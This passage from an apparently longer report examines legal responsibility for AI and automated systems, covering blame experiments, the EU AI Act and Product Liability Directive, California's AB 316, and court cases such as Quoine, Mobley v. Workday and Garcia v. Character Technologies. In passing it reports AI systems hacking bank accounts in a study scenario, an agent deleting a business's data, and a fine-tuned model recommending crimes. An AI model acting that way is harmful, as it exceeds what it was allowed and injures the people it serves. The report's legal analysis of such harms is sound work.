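Porter and colleagues reject a duty to take over instantly because people cannot carry it out. A driving-simulator experiment described in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) supports this. When the automation reached its limits in a bend, none of the 32 drivers managed to stay in their lane. When the car braked for no reason in another test, 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator. Half of the group had received the kind of information found in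 car manuals, so at least nine informed drivers failed to override the braking. This is a problem for Matthias's account of ordinary machines, in which the manual passes control to the operator, because telling drivers what to do doesn't make them able to do it in time.

### Blame when the user sets only the goal

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how much the blame a goal-setter receives depends on what they specified. Participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. Between 52 and 56 people judged each version of the scenario.

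| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user set the goal of making money and told the AI to hack | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user set the goal and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

A user who set only the goal received 37 points less blame than one who also ordered the hacking. Participants blamed the user who set only the goal no more than one whose AI chose its own goal. People who hope a vague instruction will protect them from blame may therefore be right, but the user in this story asked for something innocent. Somebody who keeps an instruction vague to get the hacking is as much to blame as somebody who orders it, and a jury would have to decide which kind of user it was judging.

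In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either ignored warning signs in its own tests or not run the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI. Participants rated each party separately, so raising one party's rating did not require lowering another's.

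Designers and operators need to know what juries and the public will do, and ratings like these help to predict it. The ratings are less reliable as evidence of who deserves blame, because they also vary with details that should not matter. When Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, blame for the user who had set only the goal fell from about 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The machine in Awad's study likewise made the same mistake whether or not a person was there to share the blame.

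Other patterns in the ratings have better support. People blame a user more for ordering a crime than for requesting money, and they blame the driver who erred more than the one who didn't. Both patterns follow from intention and fault, which most people would accept on reflection as reasons for blame. Those reasons justify the judgments, and the number of participants who agreed adds little further support.

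### Where the machine's share of blame goes

Many people blame the machine, which cannot pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as one in which an agent deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among only the victim, the user and the company.

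In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did not have to believe it had feelings to blame it. Two thirds of the participants rated the AI systems they use at zero for both pleasure and pain, and seeing a mind in such systems was at most weakly related to blaming them. Some participants treated the AI as partly independent, while others thought it could do only what its deployer allowed. One juror who held the latter view still assigned the AI 35% of the fault for deleting the files.

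In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When dividing the fault without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. The deployer's share therefore fell, whereas it would have risen to 55% if the deployer had taken over the AI's share. If all three had kept their relative shares, the victim would have had about 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%.

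Of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI, 71 increased the share of blame given to the victim, the user or both by more than a small margin. This counts every answer in which the deployer did not take on all of the AI's share, and Nguyen and colleagues do not insist that the deployer should. Compared with a baseline that keeps the relative shares the same, the victim's or user's share rose in 26 of 95 sets, or 27%. Some of these increases may be ordinary inconsistency, since people often answer a little differently when asked the same question twice, and the margin was only 1.5 points when the AI's share was 15%.

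Even a few such changes can cost the victim a lot of money. If a court reduces an award by the victim's share of the fault, the juror in the manuscript case would have cut the compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000, although the victim's conduct had not changed.

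## How legislation and courts assign responsibility

Whether a victim loses money in this way depends on the law the court must apply. The European Union sets safety duties for AI systems that it doesn't set for other software, but it decides who pays for an injury under the same law that covers ordinary consumer products. American courts rely mainly on older law, to which California added a short statute in 2025.

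### What counts as an AI system

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, has stated or unstated objectives, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can affect its surroundings. The Act's preamble excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The law therefore draws roughly the same line between learned systems and ordinary automation as the gap view does, based on whether people wrote the rules themselves.

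The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply this definition. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a system needs some autonomy, but producing an output that nobody controls by hand or specifies exactly is enough. It does not have to keep learning in operation, so the home-heating policy with fixed weights still counts. The decisive test is inference, which the Commission links mainly to the building phase, when a technique such as machine learning derives a model from data.

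The Act also covers some systems whose rules were written by people. The Commission includes expert systems because they draw conclusions about new cases from facts and rules that experts have written down. Matthias thought people could always inspect and correct such a system, so the Act covers machines that he regarded as under control.

The guidelines do not mention thermostats or PID loops, and the Commission wants each system assessed individually. Applying its tests to four controllers gives the following results.

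| System | How the tests apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Household thermostat | People wrote the whole rule for turning the furnace on and off | Not an AI system |
| PID loop | Engineers chose the formula and the three gains; the integral term stores past error but never changes the rule | Not an AI system |
| Linear model that predicts tomorrow's heating demand | A program fitted the coefficients to data, but the guidelines exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can achieve | Probably not an AI system, though the use may matter |
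| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning to run a heat pump | Training found the policy from rewards, as in the Commission's example of a robot arm that learns to grasp | An AI system |

The exclusion for simple statistical methods avoids classifying identical controllers differently. In the toy process of the first section, an engineer could set the gain to 0.55 by hand, or training with a penalty of 1 could find the same number. Either way, the controller would behave the same, and anyone could compare its gain with the safe range. If only the method of construction mattered, only the trained controller would be an AI system.

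Other controllers are harder to classify. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but excludes a chess program that searches through moves using scoring rules people wrote. Model predictive control, which searches for the best plan using a model people wrote, resembles both the listed methods and the excluded program. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains, are also doubtful cases. Under the guidelines, a system that adjusts itself only to improve computational performance may fall outside the definition, but an adaptive autopilot's adjustments change how the aircraft flies.

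The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised the guidelines soon after a first version appeared in February 2025, and the passages it criticised are still in the July text. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (ICCL, 2025) objects first to the treatment of logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the total into a probability. The Commission lists it among the established optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. ICCL replies that the Act would cover the same method if an authority used it to decide who receives public benefits. ICCL also objects that the guidelines exclude some systems that the Commission admits can infer, even though the Act's preamble treats a system as going beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling.

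The council's third objection is to the Commission's reasons. The guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and they exclude some machine learning because of its performance. The council calls the first reason "bizarre", but established use is slightly more relevant to assigning responsibility than the council suggests, because engineers usually know more about how an old method fails. Performance is a worse test. The guidelines exclude a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth, partly because it performs about as well as established methods. A manufacturer might make the same argument for a neural heating controller that matches a PID loop on average. But D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers performed almost equally well in ordinary conditions and very differently in others, so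 equal performance does not show that a designer can foresee the failures equally well.

### Providers and deployers

Meeting the definition has few consequences on its own. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Most of the detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are used as safety parts of certain regulated products or for sensitive purposes such as hiring and deciding on public benefits.

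The Act divides these duties mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider, usually the designer, develops a system or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, which this report calls the operator, uses the system under its own authority. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover both parties and several others, such as importers. A householder who uses a learned thermostat at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

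The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system, write instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also complete an assessment before selling the system and monitor its performance afterwards. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and monitor the system in use. Neither has to predict individual outputs. These are role responsibilities, as Porter and colleagues describe them. They fit the instrument view well because every duty belongs to a person or an organisation and depends on what that party can do.

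An operator can take on the designer's duties by changing a system. Under the current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. A clinic might do this by fine-tuning a diagnostic model on its own images.
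3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. The travel company would do this if it set its booking agent to rank job applicants.

The AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Changes planned in advance do not count, much as under the FDA's change plans for medical devices. It is less clear how much unplanned fine-tuning counts. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a CERRE report published in June 2026, says that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

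When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the system concerned, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. This rule is sensible because the original designer knows about rejected versions and earlier failures that the clinic or travel company could never discover. But the original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A travel company that ignored such a statement would be at fault. It would also take on a designer's duties without knowing what the original designer knows, and the job applicants would bear the risk.

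Most of these duties have yet to take effect. A 2026 amendment, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains and which people call the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The dates now in force are in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026:

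| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The Commission had proposed waiting until technical standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as CERRE explains. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply.

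According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment also moved the machinery regulation to a different list in the Act, to avoid applying two overlapping sets of rules. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products on that list. The safety of a learned controller in a factory press will therefore be governed mainly by machinery law, which also covers the ordinary controllers beside it.

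### Defective products

The AI Act does not give injured people a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal in October 2026. Later that month, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back, with one Green member arguing that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

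European product liability law, which already covers goods such as phone chargers, will soon cover learned models too. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives 9 December because it summarizes the original text, before an official correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day.

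The Directive defines software as a product, whether or not it learns. The only exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

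Suppose the learned heating controller shuts off on a freezing night, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins the householder's furniture. A claim against the manufacturer might go as follows:

1. **Plausibility.** The householder presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a temperature record and a plumber's report.
2. **Disclosure.** The court orders the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, for instance its frost tests and the controller's logs. It can take measures to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the controller was defective.
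3. **Presumptions.** The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as a heater that stops in frost appears to have done. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical of that defect.
4. **Rebuttal.** The manufacturer can try to disprove whatever the court has presumed, perhaps by showing from the logs that somebody had turned the heating off.

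A further presumption covers cases with no obvious malfunction. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. This lowers the standard a good deal in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a disputed fact, but it may change little in Ireland, where judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

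The Directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, which is the excuse Matthias gave the lift manufacturer in his example. But it cannot use this defence if the defect lies in software, or in a missing safety update, that is still within its control. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so a company that can send new software to its installed lifts remains responsible for how that software behaves.

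One defence still resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is demanding because it concerns what anyone could have discovered, not what the manufacturer knew. Before 2025 nobody had reason to expect that fine-tuning on insecure code would make a model recommend crimes, but a designer could have discovered it by asking the finished model questions on other subjects. The test also covers the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer can lose the defence after the sale if researchers publish a way to find the defect during that time.

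The Directive mostly does not cover operators. A clinic that only uses a diagnostic model is not liable under it, although it may be liable for negligence under national law. If the clinic substantially modifies the model outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service, it counts as a manufacturer. It can then avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. This test is much harder to apply to a neural network than to a van with new brakes, because fine-tuning a network on one subject can change its answers on others.

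When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. If a heat-pump company builds in another firm's learned controller, the householder can sue either and leave them to divide the cost. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a third party, though it may pay less if the injured person was also at fault. In the experiment with mock jurors, some moved the AI's share of the blame to its user and others moved it to the victim. Under the Directive, only blaming the victim could reduce the victim's compensation.

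The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, loss of non-professional data, and the financial losses that follow from these. The executive in Matthias's story, who lost money because he missed a meeting, could claim nothing under it, and neither could a customer whose booking agent bought the wrong ticket. Much of the harm that language-model agents do is likely to be purely financial, and claims for it will depend on contracts and national law.

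The Directive largely fits the instrument view, since it treats a learned model as a product like any other and holds its manufacturer responsible for it. It also imposes a strict rule on the designer, which the law of animals does not. However, this rule is narrower than full strict liability because a company pays only for harm caused by defects. The company therefore does not have to count all the harm its model may do when deciding whether to release it, and making companies do so was the main economic advantage of full strict liability.

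### California's ban on one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies when someone claims that AI harmed them and sues a person or company that "developed, modified, or used" it. The defendant may not argue as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Legislators passed the law as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports no case in which this defence had succeeded. Its one example of an attempt is from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before flying. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity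 that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal considered it irrelevant whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page of the airline's website.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the earlier version. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final law explicitly allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

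The designer of the heating controller could therefore no longer tell a Californian court that the controller had decided by itself to turn off the heat. But the designer could still make three arguments:

- **Causation.** The pipe was already cracked and would have burst with the heating on.
- **Foreseeability.** No reasonable designer could have expected the controller to fail in this way.
- **Fault of others.** The installer ignored an instruction to fit a frost alarm.

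The second argument is very close to Matthias's, which never depended on blaming the machine. The new law rules out that kind of blame but still lets a defendant present evidence that nobody could have predicted the machine's behaviour. In a negligence case, a designer who could not have foreseen that kind of harm may still win, leaving the victim with nothing. The law also leaves the victim's burden of proof unchanged. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, made this point in the committee's analysis and would have liked the state to go further.

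The law puts into statute the core of the instrument view, that nobody can transfer responsibility to a tool. It does not settle the harder question of how much designers should foresee. Its definition of AI resembles the European one but does not explicitly exclude rules that people wrote, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a PID loop. The answer would make little practical difference, because a court would be unlikely to accept that a PID loop had acted on its own account either.

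### Whose knowledge counts: Quoine v. B2C2

Courts have also had to decide what a program's owner "knew" when no one was watching it. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided the leading case in February 2020, and it concerned an ordinary program with no learned parts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices automatically. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices, and most orders disappeared. B2C2's software then used a price that its programmer had set for such situations, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold its ether for roughly 250 times the market price.

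Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. In contract law, this argument usually requires that the other side knew of the mistake, but only computers had taken part in the trades.

Most of the judges held that when deterministic programs make a contract, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. They considered what he knew or foresaw from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He would have had the necessary knowledge if he had expected that only somebody making a mistake would accept the price of 10, and had set it to profit from that. The judges found that he did not have this knowledge, and B2C2 won on the contract. Lord Mance, a British judge on the court, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader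 would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. No higher court in Singapore can review the decision.

Under the majority's approach, a court considers what the person who configured the program had in mind. This suits a program whose rules somebody wrote. It would be much harder to apply if training had produced the price of 10, because the programmer might never have thought about that price or the conditions that led to it. A court could then find that nobody had the relevant knowledge, and the owner would keep the profit.

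A neural network with fixed weights can also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so "deterministic" does not quite describe the difference. The majority's test works for B2C2's program because a person chose the price and could have had reasons for it. Lord Mance's test does not depend on such a person, so it would work equally well for a learned program. His test resembles the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin recommend for agents without intentions.

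### Software that screens applicants: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a personnel software company, in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

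American discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday was not the employer for these jobs. But in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, employers had delegated the rejection of unsuitable applicants, a traditional part of hiring, to Workday. She distinguished this from software that mechanically applies criteria the employer has set, and saw no reason to treat the delegation differently because a program did the work instead of a person. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

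This is the closest any of the three courts came to the special rules modelled on employees and agents. But the agent in Judge Lin's theory is Workday, a company that can pay damages, not its software. The theory also helps with a problem the employer analogy left unsolved, because under it the designer can be liable as well as the operator. A designer that takes over part of an operator's job may owe duties directly to the people affected.

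The distinction depends on how much of the decision the employer handed over, not really on whether the rules were learned or written. A program that rejected applicants using a scoring formula Workday's engineers had written by hand would perform the same part of hiring, but a learned model that only sorted applications by date would not.

Hilbert counts *Mobley* among the cases that hold AI companies to account, and describes a company "held liable as a principal" for what its AI agent did. This reverses the roles, since the employers are the principals in Judge Lin's theory. It also overstates the result, since as of June 2026 no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In 2025 the court let the case proceed provisionally as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. In June 2026 Workday lost an attempt to remove the claims under California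 law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The judge found that having its headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for those claims, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

### A chatbot as a product: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google, alleging among other things that the product was defectively designed. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's words and the public's right to receive them.

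In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also accepted that Character.AI could be a product in Garcia's claims where they concerned defects in the app, such as inadequate age checks, and not the ideas its characters expressed.

A model's unpredictability can count against its designer as well as in the designer's favour. Hilbert discusses a proposal by Austin and Levy that speech requires "speech certainty", meaning that speakers know what they are saying as they say it. The engineers who train a chatbot do not know what words it will produce for a particular user. This ignorance may excuse them on the gap view, but it also makes it harder, on Austin and Levy's proposal, for their company to claim the words as its own protected speech. The company could still rely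 on listeners' rights, which do not depend on what the speaker knew.

Judge Conway's approach fits the instrument view, because it focuses on the choices people made about the app. It is also easier to apply to a learned model than the majority's test in *Quoine*, because a court can decide whether a company should have checked users' ages without establishing that anyone knew what the chatbot would say. But an app's design may be hard to separate from its words. If training rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking, that reward is a design choice whose effects appear only in what the chatbot says.

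In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will resolve this in her case. Other judges may cite the preliminary ruling in her lawsuit but do not have to follow it.
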